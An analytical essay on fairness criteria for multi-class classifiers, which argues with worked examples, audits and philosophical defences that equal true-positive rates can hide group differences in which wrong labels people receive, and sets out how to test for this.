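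Equalized odds gives the stronger guarantee that, for each true class, the expected harm from errors is the same in both groups, however harmful each kind of error is. Only equalized odds guarantees this, because if the groups' confusion-matrix rows for a class differ, their expected harm also differs for some assignment of harms to errors. But the guarantee assumes that each kind of error is equally harmful in both groups. A wrongly refused loan may hurt people without savings more, and neither criterion accounts for this if one group has fewer savings.

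When the true-positive rates differ, the bound needs a second term, the TPR gap times the largest error cost. In the earlier triage example with unequal rates, the classifier rated 10% of group 1's urgent patients as routine and 30% as emergencies. In group 2, it rated 30% as routine and 20% as emergencies. If rating a patient too low costs 4 and too high costs 1, the expected cost per urgent patient is 0.7 in group 1 and 1.4 in group 2, a difference of 0.7. The TPR gap of 0.10 contributes at most 0.4 to the bound and the remainder of 0.10 contributes at most 0.3, so this example reaches the bound too.

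Because some errors benefit the person, groups with equal true-positive rates can differ even more in how errors affect them. Grazioso and colleagues describe a lender that sorts applicants into prime, subprime and reject, and wrongly rejects 15% of true subprime applicants in one group but 45% in another. Suppose the lender classifies half of each group's subprime applicants correctly, so the true-positive rates are equal. It then upgrades 35% of the first group's subprime applicants to prime, but only 5% of the second's. If a wrong rejection counts as −1 and an upgrade as +0.5, the lender's errors leave subprime applicants in the first group better off by 0.025 on average, and those in the second worse off by 0.425.

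A developer who knows the costs can prevent this without full equalized odds by adding to TPR parity one equation per class that requires the expected cost to match across groups. For 28 classes and two groups, this makes 56 equations instead of 756. They are all linear in the replacement probabilities, so the label-replacement method can handle them, but agreeing on the costs is harder.

If people can agree only on which errors are equivalent, they can merge those errors and require equal rates for each merged kind. Sabato and colleagues allow for this in their measure of unfairness. In their example, an auditor of a model that predicts votes might treat predictions of two similar parties as the same mistake. The merging can depend on the true class, so an auditor could count "physician" and "dentist" as one kind of error for surgeons but not for teachers.

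### Recidivism and diagnosis

Putzel and Lee argue for equalized odds using the example of a model that predicts whether an offender will reoffend within one year, two years, three years or never. They argue that predicting three years for someone who reoffends after one is much worse than predicting it for someone who reoffends after two, so the rate of each kind of error should match across groups.

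The conclusion doesn't quite follow from that comparison. The two errors happen to people in different true classes, and TPR parity is adequate when the seriousness of an error depends only on the true class. A better comparison would use two errors that are not equally serious for people in the same true class. Such errors are easy to find. For someone who reoffends after one year, for example, a prediction of three years is further from the truth than a prediction of two.

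The problem is clearer among people who never reoffend. Suppose the model correctly classifies 70% of them in each group, and its errors split as follows.

| People who never reoffend | Predicted never | Predicted three years | Predicted two years | Predicted one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A court will detain 5% of these people in group 1 and 20% in group 2 if it detains everyone whom the model expects to reoffend within a year. Comparing true-positive rates would not reveal this difference.

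Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025) give a medical example in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*. A patient whose heart attack is misdiagnosed as an anxiety attack may be denied care, while one whose heart attack is misdiagnosed as a stroke may only have care delayed. They worry that if one group gets a certain misdiagnosis more often, this could lead to unwanted differences in treatment and could indicate bias in the diagnosis.

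The first reason is about how much harm each error does, so the bound applies to it. The second would remain even if the two misdiagnoses were equally harmful. A model that tends to mistake women's heart attacks for anxiety and men's for strokes may have learned a stereotype from past diagnoses, and may apply it to other conditions where errors do more harm. But this pattern is weaker evidence of a stereotype than it looks, because symptoms can also differ between groups. If women's heart attacks resemble anxiety attacks more closely in the recorded data, the model could make different errors without any bias in the labels, though the women would still get worse care.

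### Measured cases are hard to find

To show that this happens in practice, a study would have to find groups for which the classifier has similar true-positive rates but makes different errors. Most audits aren't designed to look for such groups.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 702,206 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs from ten public datasets. It compares race and sex groups within the same hospital, using one decision threshold for everyone. It finds that the group with the lowest false-positive rate also tends to have the lowest true-positive rate, so the same threshold is in effect stricter for some groups than for others.

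The models output a yes or no for each finding. A missed pneumonia therefore counts the same whether the model classifies the lung as healthy or as having a different disease. Even a very large audit of true-positive rates can't show whether groups get different wrong diagnoses.

Programs that recognise emotions in faces choose among several labels. In *From Bias to Balance*, Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on three sets of photographs. It recognised fear in 57.5% of Black people's fearful faces and 44.9% of White people's. But in one of the sets, it mistook fear for surprise 2.46 times as often for Black women as for White women.

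If the rates for women in that set are like the overall ones, GPT-4o made fewer errors on Black women's fear in total but more often mistook it for surprise. All of the excess would then be part of the remainder, and true-positive rates would suggest that Black women were the better-served group. But the overall rates may be a poor guide, because they combine men and women, and Chhua and colleagues also report that Black women had the highest misclassification rates across all the models they tested. The extra confusion with surprise may therefore be part of a general shortfall that TPR gaps would reveal. The ratio of 2.46 also doesn't show the size of the difference, since it could mean 2.5% against 1% or 37% against 15%.

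*Assessing Gender Bias in Predictive Algorithms using eXplainable AI* gives another sign that errors depend on the group. Besides the differences in how its network misread fear, the study found that the network often mistook men's sadness for anger. A sad person treated as angry may have more to lose than one treated as afraid. But the true-positive rates for several emotions also differed between women and men, so this isn't an example of unfairness that TPR parity would hide.

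The N2 row of the sleep-stage data is still the closest to a clean example, but it compares groups of nights rather than groups of people. It is mathematically certain that the problem can occur, but nobody has yet shown how common it is.

### People wrongly placed in a class

The harms discussed so far fall on people whom the classifier fails to recognise. A classifier can also harm people, or help them, by putting them in a class where they don't belong. For example, an innocent person may mind being labelled dangerous far more than missing out on any other label.

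The true-positive rate for a class doesn't measure which wrong labels its members receive. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of nurses and 20% of physicians in each gender, so it satisfies TPR parity for both occupations. It could still label all of the misclassified men as surgeons and none of the misclassified women, which would mean wrongly labeling 20% of male nurses and physicians as surgeons but no female ones.

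The usual measure of such mistakes is the one-vs-rest false-positive rate. If π^a_y is the share of group a that belongs to class y, the rate for class k is

Σ π^a_y · W^a[y,k] / Σ π^a_y, with both sums over all y ≠ k.

This is an average of the errors into class k, weighted by how common the other classes are in the group. The classifier affects the errors but not the weights.

Suppose that the classifier takes 10% of nurses and 30% of physicians for surgeons, regardless of gender. Among the women who aren't surgeons, 80% are nurses and 20% are physicians. Among the men, it is the other way round. The false-positive rates are then

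- women: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14
- men: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26

In the example, a man who isn't a surgeon is almost twice as likely to be labelled one as a woman who isn't a surgeon, even though the confusion matrices for men and women can be identical and full equalized odds can hold. The algebra behind the cost bound also limits the difference between these two probabilities. Under equalized odds, it is at most the total variation distance between the groups' class shares (0.6) times the range of the error rates (0.2). This limit is 0.12, which equals the difference in the example.

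People who know the debate about two-class risk scores could easily misread such a result. Grazioso and colleagues recount the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of White people. Class shares can't explain that ratio, because everyone outside the "will reoffend" class belongs to the same true class, but they can explain such a ratio when there are three or more classes. An auditor can remove their influence by computing both groups' rates with the same class shares. With equal numbers of nurses and physicians, for example, both rates above become 0.20.

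Whether to remove the influence of the class shares is a separate question. The classifier treats individual nurses and physicians the same whatever their gender, but a recruiter searching for surgeons will find that label less reliable for men. If surgeons make up 20% of each gender and the classifier recognises 80% of them, the label "surgeon" is right for 59% of the women who get it and 43% of the men, so the recruiter may learn to distrust it for men.

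No correction can equalize both the errors and the reliability of the labels across groups in a case like this. Grazioso and colleagues prove that equalized odds is incompatible with equal reliability if the class shares differ between groups and some label is given at least occasionally to members of every class. Equal reliability means that people who get the same label have the same chance of belonging to any given true class, whatever their group.

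The same distinction matters for a result about faces. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two emotion-recognition models on photographs of people of seven observed races. They then sampled the faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, and checked how many were smiling.

| Observed race | Share smiling among faces labelled negative |
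|---|---|
| White | 23.4% |
| Latino | 29.8% |
| Black | 33% |
| Indian | 35.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% |

Khan and Stinson reason that, among the faces an unbiased model labels negative, the share smiling would be the same for every race. That is true if people of each race smile equally often in the photographs, but not in general. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 15% of smiling faces and 50% of other faces, whatever the person's race. Among the faces labeled negative, the share smiling would be 23% in a group where half the people smile and 33% in one where 62% do. These are the figures for White and Black people, respectively.

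The models may well be biased, since the pattern holds for every other race in the table. Confirming this would require knowing how often each group smiles and how often the models label those smiles as negative. The published shares do show that a negative label is less reliable for some races than for others, which matters to anyone who acts on the label.

Adding one-vs-rest false-positive rates to TPR parity gives the classwise criterion, which still doesn't close the gap. Putzel and Lee note that this criterion lets a group have less of one error in exchange for more of another. In an extreme case, a classifier sorts people into surgeons, physicians and nurses, with each occupation equally common in both genders and every true-positive rate at 80%. For men, it labels 18% of surgeons as physicians, 18% of physicians as nurses and 18% of nurses as surgeons, and makes each reverse error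 2% of the time. For women, it swaps these percentages. Each occupation's label therefore goes to 18% of one other occupation and 2% of the remaining one, so every one-vs-rest false-positive rate is 10% in both genders. The classifier passes every one-vs-rest check, but the row gap is 0.16 for all three occupations.

Such a perfect cycle is unlikely in practice. A more common danger is that an auditor checks only the class that seems most important. In the census data that Grazioso and colleagues divided by income and education, the largest difference between women and men was 0.09 in a one-vs-rest check of the class with low income and less education, but 0.33 in the whole confusion matrix.

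### Are the differences too small to matter?

A defender of TPR parity can reply that a classifier with many classes makes most specific errors very rarely. If it labels only one surgeon in a thousand as a photographer, a slightly higher rate for women hardly matters.

The cost bound shows that this reply works when errors are rare or cost nearly the same. The remainder can't exceed the smaller of the groups' error rates, so if a classifier recognises 98% of a class in both groups and its errors cost between 1 and 4, the expected costs differ by at most 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, an eighth of the difference in the surgeon example.

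True-positive-rate parity fails as a substitute if a rare error is very harmful. If the harm of an error ranges from 1 to 100, the same 98% classifier could produce a difference of 1.98, four times the difference in the surgeon example. This range is plausible in medicine, where one wrong diagnosis leads to an extra test and another to a dying patient being sent home.

It also fails if many small differences add up in the same direction. With 28 occupations, a surgeon can be misclassified in 27 ways. Suppose that 13 of these errors are one percentage point more common for women, 13 are one point more common for men, and one is equally common. No entry differs by more than 0.01, so an auditor with that tolerance would accept the surgeon row under equalized odds. The remainder is nevertheless 0.13. If the 13 errors that are more common for women lead to badly paid jobs, and costs again run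 from 1 to 4, the expected cost can differ by up to 0.39.

Real classifiers that make many errors vary in how differently they treat groups. The decision tree that predicted types of labour was often wrong, but Sabato and colleagues estimate that it treated only 0.65% to 1.12% of about 3.8 million US births differently from the common baseline because of the mother's race. Another decision tree, which sorted people in US census data into eight classes, was wrong for 22.6% of them. When the people were grouped by state, it treated at least 8.3% of them differently from the baseline.

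Both estimates include differences in true-positive rates, so the part that TPR parity would miss is smaller. But because they are shares of the whole population, they make the treatment of small groups look better than it is. A classifier that treats every member of a minority differently from everyone else scores no more than 2% if that minority makes up 2% of the population. Even 1% of 3.8 million births is 38,000 births. Differences on that scale are probably harmless if a hospital uses the prediction only to plan how many beds it needs, but they may not be if the prediction decides whether a surgeon is on hand for a caesarean.

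## On what grounds can equal TPRs be enough?

A developer who enforces only TPR parity leaves some differences between the groups' errors in place. If those differences are tiny or harmless, they need no justification. Otherwise the developer has to explain why it matters that the classifier recognises both groups' surgeons equally often, but not which wrong labels it gives the surgeons it misses.

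### The claim to be recognised

Hardt and colleagues' case for equal opportunity is easiest to read as an argument about desert. Everyone who will repay a loan has a claim to one. The bank can't tell exactly who will repay, so it can't satisfy every claim, but it can give people with equal claims equal chances. People who will default have no claim, so the criterion requires nothing for them.

TPR parity extends this reasoning to every class, so a surgeon has a claim to be labelled a surgeon and a nurse has a claim to be labelled a nurse. This reasoning works well when people want the label they qualify for, but badly when the label is a burden. Someone who will reoffend within a year has no claim to a prediction that leads to detention. Someone who will never reoffend does have a claim not to be detained, but it concerns an off-diagonal entry of the confusion matrix. Other classes, such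 as sleep stage N2, are neither benefits nor burdens, so nobody has a claim to be given those labels.

Grazioso and colleagues list equal opportunity as "not generalizable" to many classes because the binary condition covers one true class completely, while TPR parity covers only one entry for each class.

That difference also weakens the moral argument. Equal opportunity ignores defaulters, who have no claim to a loan, but TPR parity ignores which wrong label a misclassified surgeon gets, and surgeons do have a claim. If equally qualified people deserve equal chances of the best outcome, they presumably deserve equal chances of the second-best one too, so the argument supports equalized odds. A defender of TPR parity alone has to hold that someone who doesn't get the correct label has no further complaint about which label they get instead, which is plausible when the label is a prize but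 not when it is a diagnosis.

Hardt and colleagues also argue from incentives. If a bank predicts repayment poorly for one group, a fairness constraint forces it to accept worse decisions overall until it collects better data, which gives it a reason to do so. TPR parity provides only part of this incentive. A hospital has a reason to improve its data if it recognises emergencies less often in one group, but not if it recognises them equally often and sends one group's missed emergencies to the routine queue and the other's to the urgent queue.

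### When every outcome is good

Putzel and Lee suggest TPR parity for a college that sorts admitted students into an honours programme, a scholarship or a regular place. All three outcomes are positive, so they think differences between the groups' errors may not be critical.

The outcomes are still worth different amounts. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the students who qualify for a regular place get one, and the rest get something better. In group 1, 18% get a scholarship and 2% get an honours place, while in group 2 the percentages are reversed. If a scholarship is worth €10,000 and an honours place brings no money, students who qualify for a regular place gain an average of €1,800 from the classifier's mistakes in group 1 and €200 in group 2. Nobody gets a bad outcome, but group 2 could reasonably complain, especially if the college has a fixed scholarship budget.

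A defender could reply that inequality stops mattering once everyone has enough, a view called sufficientarianism, but this would excuse unequal true-positive rates as well as unequal errors. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* derives a group fairness criterion from this view: the share of people who have enough should be the same in every group. If every admitted student has enough, that share is 100% in both groups whatever the classifier does, so the criterion gives no reason to require TPR parity.

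The defence depends on a narrower premise, that the correct placement matters to students and all the wrong ones are about equally good for them. That could be true of a program that assigns students to seminars by interest, but it is much less likely when one of the placements comes with money.

### Equal benefit

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, make premises like this one explicit. They borrow equitability from economics, where it means that everyone gets the same utility from their own outcome. This is too strict for most classifiers, since it would force a bank to approve or refuse everyone unless it decided by lottery. They therefore require only that average utility be equal across groups, which they call group equitability.

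To apply this to TPR parity, let u_y(k) be the utility to a member of class y of getting label k. The average utility of group a's members in class y is

Σ W^a[y,k] · u_y(k), summing over all classes k.

If the correct label is worth 1 and every other label 0, the sum is just the true-positive rate W^a[y,y]. More generally, if the correct label is worth v and every wrong one w, the sum is w + (v − w) · W^a[y,y]. As long as v and w differ, two groups have the same average utility exactly when they have the same true-positive rate. TPR parity is therefore group equitability under three assumptions:

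- The comparison is between people in the same true class. Averaging over everyone, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, would give equal accuracy instead.
- For members of any one class, all wrong labels are equally bad.
- A correct label is worth the same in every group, and so is a wrong one.

Hossain and colleagues use different utilities to derive the binary criteria. In their proof, everyone prefers class 1, including people who don't belong to it, so a defaulter also wants the loan. Applying this utility to people who will repay gives equal opportunity, and applying it to each true class separately gives equalized odds. With two classes, it makes no difference whether defaulters prefer approval or a correct refusal, because their average utilities under the two preferences always sum to 1.

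With three classes, it matters whether people benefit from being classified correctly or from receiving a particular outcome. If everyone wants the scholarship, group equitability within each true class requires the classifier to award scholarships at the same rate in both groups. This constrains one column of the confusion matrix, whereas TPR parity constrains the diagonal. An argument from equal benefit therefore supports TPR parity only if people benefit from being classified correctly. The argument fits a patient who needs the right treatment better than a student who would benefit from a scholarship even if it were awarded by mistake.

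The assumption that errors cost the same in every group can also fail. Hossain and colleagues discuss Ramnarayan's proposal to equalize the financial impact of wrongly refused loans instead of their frequency. If a refusal costs the average member of group 2 twice as much as the average member of group 1, a bank that wrongly refuses 20% of group 1's good applicants could refuse only about 10% of group 2's under this proposal. Refusing 20% in both groups would leave group 2 with twice the average loss.

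Putzel and Lee dispute another of the paper's results. Hossain and colleagues prove that if a developer doesn't know people's utilities, the only classifier guaranteed to be group equitable picks a class uniformly at random for everyone. They conclude that correcting a finished classifier can't achieve this kind of fairness in general. Putzel and Lee reply that their label-replacement method does produce fair multi-class predictions, given enough data. Both are right, because the method needs no separate data on utilities if the true label determines how much each outcome is worth. But its guarantee of equal benefit holds only for the utilities the developer assumed.

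### A criterion that developers can meet

A more practical defence is that a criterion is useful only if someone can meet it and check it. TPR parity takes much less computation than equalized odds when there are many classes, and an auditor can read 28 gaps more easily than 784. Enforcing equalized odds with too little data may also widen the gaps between groups on new people.

These are good reasons to begin with TPR parity. Equalized odds also requires equal true-positive rates, so the work isn't wasted if a stricter criterion is adopted later. Feasibility can justify doing less than equalized odds, but it isn't evidence that the remaining differences are fair. A patient whose missed heart attack is labelled as anxiety is harmed just as much, however much computing time it would have taken to prevent the error.

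Optimising for TPR parity can also make it less informative. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness measures are particularly sensitive to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Anyone who designs a fair algorithm around such a measure has to assume that the measure is an exception to this law.

For TPR parity, the danger is that a correction closes the gap in whichever way costs the least accuracy. Take the triage classifier with these rates for urgent patients:

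| Urgent patients | Predicted routine | Predicted urgent | Predicted emergency | TPR gap to group 1 | Row gap to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Group 2, before correction | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Group 2, fewer routine errors | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Group 2, fewer emergency errors | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both corrections achieve TPR parity for this class, but only the first helps the patients whom the classifier had put in the slowest queue. It halves the row gap, while the second leaves it unchanged. If most of group 2's borderline cases lie between urgent and emergency, the second correction will probably reduce accuracy less, so the software will select it. Before anyone optimised for it, the TPR gap of 0.10 was a sign that the classifier served group 2 worse. After the second correction, the TPR gap is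 zero, yet 30% of group 2's urgent patients still end up in the routine queue.

### Biased labels

All four defences, like equalized odds itself, depend on the labels in the data being correct. Grazioso and colleagues warn that any criterion that compares predictions with labels can perpetuate bias in those labels, because a classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly always passes.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients of each gender whose true class is emergency and 100 whose true class is urgent. Its staff recorded 90 of the men's emergencies correctly but only 60 of the women's, and recorded the other emergencies as urgent. One classifier copies the records exactly. Another is right about 90% of patients in each class and gender, including those the staff recorded wrongly, and its only errors are confusing the two classes.

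| Classifier | Class | TPR by the records, men | TPR by the records, women | Real TPR, men | Real TPR, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | Emergency | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Copies the records | Urgent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right 90% of the time | Emergency | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time | Urgent | 83% | 67% | 90% | 90% |

The first classifier is perfectly fair when measured against the records, but it misses four in ten of the women's emergencies. The second treats men and women identically but appears to have a 16-percentage-point gap, because correctly identifying a woman's unrecorded emergency is scored as a mistake. A developer who closed this gap by raising the women's urgent rate would send more of those women back to the slower queue.

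No calculation on the same data can reveal a problem with the labels. Hardt and colleagues prove that a test using only the true class, the prediction and the group can't distinguish between some situations that people would judge differently. An auditor therefore has to find out how the labels came about and who assigned them, because a biography's statement that its subject is a surgeon is probably more reliable than a manager's rating of who deserved promotion.

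Even accurate labels can reflect past injustice. If discrimination has kept women out of surgery, TPR parity preserves that imbalance among the surgeons the classifier recognises. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the labels, so Grazioso and colleagues consider it suitable when the labels can't be trusted. But Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other.

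### Levelling down

A developer can also achieve parity by making the classifier worse for the group it serves better. In the earlier label-replacement example, group 1's true-positive rate for emergencies fell from 0.80 to group 2's 0.72, which helped no patient in group 2.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of a standard objection to egalitarianism. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits Derek Parfit with the objection's name, although anti-egalitarians had long held the position. The argument goes as follows:

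1. If equality is good in itself, making better-off people worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody.
2. A change that is better for nobody can't be an improvement in any respect.
3. Equality is therefore not good in itself.

Temkin questions the principle behind the second step. A more common reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect but worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that most egalitarians are pluralists of this kind. He argues that, on one way of measuring how bad inequality is, the objection still limits them to giving equality minimal weight.

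*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) distinguishes another version of the objection, which is that egalitarians must sometimes tell people to reduce inequality even though nobody benefits, and argues that the usual pluralist reply fails against it. This version is more relevant here because a fairness constraint is an instruction to act. A solver that has to meet exact TPR parity will remove the last bit of the gap however much accuracy is lost. A pluralist should therefore prefer a tolerance, or a penalty that weighs the gap against accuracy.

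No real system gives everyone what they ought to get, and Hertweck and colleagues reply that a group fairness criterion checks only whether the shortfalls fall more heavily on one group. They imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin, which is unjust to many applicants but isn't biased against any group. Because a group criterion isn't meant to show that a system is good, the developer needs a separate standard for that.

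Hertweck and colleagues discuss "leveling up", a proposal by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. With a minimum of 0.70, the triage classifier could keep its emergency rates of 0.80 and 0.72. Hertweck and colleagues think this is right for people who believe that 70% is enough and a gap above it doesn't matter. People who see the gap itself as a sign of injustice still need a test of equality, and Hertweck and colleagues concede that enforcing one can level down.

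The objection is much weaker when the classifier allocates something scarce. If a college has 30 scholarships, lowering one group's true-positive rate frees scholarships for the other. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares equal opportunity with max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under some technical conditions, max-min fairness gives every group the same number of correct awards per member, so the two criteria agree if the same share of each group qualifies. Suppose instead that 40 of 100 applicants qualify in group 1 and 20 of 100 in group 2, and that every scholarship goes to someone qualified. Equal opportunity gives 20 scholarships to group 1 and 10 to group 2, so the true-positive rate is 50% in both. Max-min fairness gives 15 to each, so the rates are 37.5% and 75%.

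When the total benefit isn't fixed, levelling down can leave some people worse off without helping anyone. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) studied a system that Meta uses to comply with a discrimination settlement. The system made the delivery of ads for opportunities such as jobs more even by the settlement's measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement didn't prohibit this, and although its measures weren't true-positive rates, TPR parity doesn't prohibit levelling down either.

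As a safeguard, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal average utility only as long as no group does worse than it would without a fairness rule. (The printed sentence has "better off", but the argument makes sense only with "worse off".) Another safeguard is a Rawlsian criterion, which focuses on the worst-off group. In the accept-or-reject model of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving this criterion more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas giving equality more weight can lower the advantaged group's.

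Such safeguards are harder to meet with many classes. A bank can approve more people in every group, but a hospital that moves patients into the emergency class takes them from other classes, where some were correctly placed. Raising group 2's true-positive rate for the emergency class to 0.80 would therefore usually lower its rate for another class. A better model could avoid this, and Hardt and colleagues hope their constraint will encourage investment in one.

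TPR parity is sometimes preferable because enforcing equalized odds can cause levelling down. The first triage classifier already satisfied TPR parity, and enforcing equalized odds by replacing labels would have made it recognise fewer urgent patients in both groups.

### What EU law requires

EU law doesn't settle the choice between the two criteria, since neither the AI Act nor Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 specifies a fairness metric. Grazioso and colleagues explain that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. They give 2 December 2027 as the date this duty begins to apply, under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education.

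The law on indirect discrimination covers an apparently neutral practice that would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A statistical difference between groups, which a fairness metric measures, is not discrimination by itself. But it can be enough for a court to presume discrimination, and the company then has to prove that it treated people equally.

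Equal true-positive rates are therefore useful evidence but not a complete defence. If recruiting software recognises 80% of surgeons of each gender but labels far more of the misclassified women than of the misclassified men as nurses, female surgeons could argue that this puts them at a particular disadvantage. The company could try to justify the difference, but it would struggle to show that leaving it uncorrected was necessary if the only obstacle to correcting it was an hour of computing time.

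## How should a classifier that meets TPR parity be tested?

An audit of a classifier that meets TPR parity needs records that were not used to train or correct the model. It must compare true-positive rates across groups, as well as the other rates that equalized odds requires to be equal. The result depends on how the auditor combines the gaps between groups into one figure, and on the number of people in each class and group.

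### Four ways to summarise the gaps

Suppose that three models each sort people into four classes. For every class, the auditor subtracts the women's true-positive rate from the men's.

| Model | Gaps in the four classes | Largest | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.09, −0.09, 0.09, −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
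| C | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Model A is the fairest by mean absolute gap, B by signed mean gap, and C by both maximum gap and root mean square gap. The last two measures rank A and B in opposite order, since A has the larger maximum gap and B the larger root mean square.

The largest gap suits an auditor who wants a limit that no class may exceed, for example when every class is a medical condition. Grazioso and colleagues use it and link it to Rawls's principle of judging a system by how it treats the worst-off group. The link is loose, because rates of 0.99 and 0.80 have a larger gap than rates of 0.45 and 0.40, although the worst-off group does much better in the first case. Anyone who holds the Rawlsian view should also report the lowest true-positive rate.

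The mean absolute gap describes the typical class, or the typical person if the auditor weights each class by its size. The root mean square gives large gaps more weight and allows comparison with published results on Bias in Bios. The signed mean shows whether the model works worse for one group overall, but it can't test parity, because model B scores zero on it. These averages should cover only the K diagonal entries, since including hundreds of small off-diagonal ones shrinks the result.

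### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a classifier with 28 classes correctly identifies 80% of the members of every class in both groups, and the test data contain 100 members of each class from each group. The standard error of a TPR gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 0.057.

The rates of specific errors are much harder to compare than true-positive rates. If the errors are spread evenly over the 27 wrong classes, each has a rate of about 0.007. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of about 0.012, which is larger than the rate. An auditor using a standard test at the 5% level would need about 3,100 members of the class from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group suffers a particular error twice as often as the other. About 290 from each group would give the same chance of detecting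 a difference between true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70.

Chance affects the summary measures to different degrees. In this example there are no real gaps, but the largest measured gap would average about 0.13. The root mean square gap would be about 0.06 and the mean absolute gap about 0.05, while the signed mean would usually be within 0.02 of zero. The largest gap is affected most because the largest of 28 gaps is usually one that chance has inflated. This makes it risky to compare the largest gaps of two models tested on different amounts of data.

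Subtracting the average squared standard error before taking the square root approximately corrects the root mean square. If the measured value is 0.10 and every standard error is 0.057, the corrected value is √(0.10² − 0.057²), or about 0.08. The largest gap has no equally simple correction.

#### Intervals

A 95% interval for one TPR gap in this example extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate. If none of the 28 classes had a real gap, at least one such interval would still exclude zero 76% of the time. Widening every interval to 0.18 either side reduces this to about 5%.

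The auditor should check whether the whole confidence interval for the TPR gap lies within the tolerance. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to show parity, because small samples give wide intervals. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a measured gap of exactly zero, passing this check takes about 500 members of the class from each group.

In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) study how to choose between several classifiers as new cases arrive. They represent uncertainty about each group's rate with a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value is. If all values are equally plausible at first, 80 correct predictions out of 100 give Beta(81, 21). An auditor can draw many pairs of rates from two groups' distributions and use the middle 95% of the differences as an interval for the gap.

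For many classes, Kher and colleagues replace the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which covers a set of class probabilities at once. If an auditor uses it for a row of the confusion matrix and starts with one imaginary case per class, 28 classes add 28 imaginary cases to the 100 real ones, and the estimated true-positive rate falls from 0.80 to 0.63. Random draws from the distribution also almost never give a remainder of exactly zero, so an interval made from them can't show that the remainder is zero.

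#### Permutation tests

A permutation test works better for the largest gap and the remainder. The auditor shuffles the group labels among people in the same true class, recalculates the measure, and repeats this several thousand times to find the range of results expected from chance alone. In the 28-class example, the largest gap would exceed 0.18 in about 5% of the shuffles. A measured value of 0.13 would be unremarkable, while 0.25 would be strong evidence of a real gap.

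To test the kinds of error separately, the auditor should shuffle group labels only among the misclassified members of each class. This leaves every true-positive rate unchanged, so an unusual result must come from differences in which wrong labels the groups receive. If one person contributes many records, as in the sleep-stage data, the auditor has to move all of that person's records together.

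#### Pooling and minimum counts

Merging similar wrong labels also reduces noise. If the auditor sorts the 27 wrong classes into four equally common kinds of error, each kind has a rate of 0.05, and the difference in that rate between groups has a standard error of 0.03. The average remainder that chance produces then falls from about 0.10 to about 0.03.

The auditor should choose which kinds of error to merge before seeing the results, and merge only those that do about the same harm. In the surgeon example, men's errors went mostly to "physician" and women's to "nurse". Merging those two labels into "other health worker" would remove the entire remainder and hide this difference.

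Some combinations of group and class will still be too small to test reliably. If the true-positive rate is 0.80, estimating the difference between two groups with a standard error of 0.03 requires about 360 people from each group who belong to the class. An auditor can set a minimum like this in advance, but should report the classes below it as untested. Omitting them would make the classifier look fairer than the test has shown, and models often perform worst on rare classes.

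### Testing one class against the rest

Many auditors avoid multi-class measures by combining all classes but one and applying a standard two-class test. Grazioso and colleagues measured how much this changes the result. They trained random forests on the census data and student records and tested them on ten held-out parts of each dataset. For each part, they took the largest difference between any two groups in any entry of the confusion matrix, and they averaged the ten values. They also merged the same predictions into "this class" and "any other class" and measured equalized odds again.

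The census classes are, in order, low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The student classes are dropout, enrolled, and graduate.

| Data and groups | Gap over all classes | First class against the rest | Second class against the rest | Third class against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.178 |
| Census, White or non-White | 0.119 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.102 |
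| Students, gender | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
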